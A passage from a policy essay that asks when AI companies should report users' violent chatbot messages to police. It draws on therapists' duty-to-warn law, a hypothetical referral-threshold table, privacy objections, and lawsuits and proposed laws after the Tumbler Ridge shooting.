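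His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious gap, because a man who describes a method without being asked has revealed more than one who answers a chatbot's question about how he would do it. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the importance of examining the whole conversation.

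### A therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced a similar problem for decades. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

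Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Many other American states impose a similar duty, while some permit a warning but don't require one.

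The American Psychiatric Association argued in the case that therapists can't reliably predict violence. The court answered that therapists didn't have to be right every time, so long as they used the judgement expected of their profession. No established profession reads strangers' chatbot conversations for signs of murder, so a court would have trouble deciding what a competent reviewer should have noticed.

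A therapist can also ask the patient whether he owns a gun, watch how he reacts, see him again at a later appointment and, in some cases, have him admitted to hospital. OpenAI's reviewer has a transcript and perhaps an email address. ChatGPT itself could ask about the gun, but it can't check the answer. The company does have one advantage, because some people tell a chatbot things they would never tell a therapist.

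In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered when danger to the public can override even a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. It looked for a clear, serious and imminent risk to an identifiable person or group, but it treated imminence as a matter of urgency, so an attack some time in the future could qualify. On a narrower reading, an attack eight months away isn't imminent, and a company that waited for imminence in that sense would miss most long-planned attacks.

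The Berkeley psychologist did call the police. British Columbia's lawsuit claims that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy" in Tumbler Ridge. That is possible, but much would have depended on what officers found when they visited and what the law allowed them to do.

### Lowering the threshold

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers sort 10,000 flagged accounts into three groups. These numbers are invented, since no company has published real ones.

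| What the user wrote | Accounts | Real plans | Referrals per real plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target and a time | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Repeated violent talk, no details | 1,800 | 9 | 200 |
| A single violent remark | 8,000 | 2 | 4,000 |

If OpenAI refers only the first group to the police, it misses 11 of the 31 real plans. Referring the second group too would catch nine of those 11, but would also send another 1,791 harmless people to the police. The two groups together average 69 referrals per real plan, but the second group alone averages 200. A company considering a lower threshold should look at the ratio for the people it would add, rather than the overall average.

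Whether 200 referrals per real plan is too many depends on what happens to the other 199 people. Many people would accept 199 hour-long visits from a trained officer to prevent a killing, but few would accept jailing 199 people for 54 days each. OpenAI chooses whom to refer but has little control over what the police do next. Because that varies enormously between countries, OpenAI has good reason to publish where its referrals go.

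People also change what they write once they know who may read it. A person planning an attack can call it fiction or switch to an open-weight model on his own computer. A mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be horrified by unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby, which she will never act on. If she is afraid to describe them, she may not learn that they are a treatable symptom.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in therapy. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients stopped confiding in therapists, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate seems too large to be accurate, given how few killers are in therapy, but it undermines the assumption that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

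OpenAI can take steps short of contacting the police. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI can also notify a teenager's parents about signs of acute distress if the parents and teenager have linked their accounts. A parent usually knows far more about the teenager than a reviewer does and can talk to him in person. But the parent may be the person he is angry with, or the reason he is distressed.

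### Lawsuits and proposed laws

The Tumbler Ridge victims and their families have also sued OpenAI in California. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Someone working in those areas might also have held the facts missing from the chats. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, says the province sued in California because that is where OpenAI decided not to report. Altman has apologised publicly. In response to the province's lawsuit, OpenAI said it remains committed to working with governments and the police.

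The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that Sharma has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. The province's independent privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI was challenging that order at the end of October.

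The federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation in February unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly. OpenAI promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to improve how it detects banned users who return. The government has since reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

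Solomon and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. These experts might understand a remark about a local school or gang better than a reviewer in San Francisco. But the arrangement would also let more strangers read private chats.

Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, raises a broader objection in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, where she questions how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Her objection is strongest against a law that makes companies search everyone's conversations for threats. In the United States, such a law could also turn the companies into government agents under the Fourth Amendment, the problem Lu raised about cloud providers.

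A narrower law could require a company's reviewers to tell the police only when they conclude that a user poses a serious and credible danger, and executives couldn't overrule them. The law could protect reviewers who made an honest mistake in either direction, so that they didn't report everything odd, as banks tend to. If British Columbia's allegation is true, this law would have led to a call to the RCMP in June 2025. A company could escape the duty by employing fewer reviewers, so the law would also have to require a minimum level of review, which would revive part of Polsky's objection.
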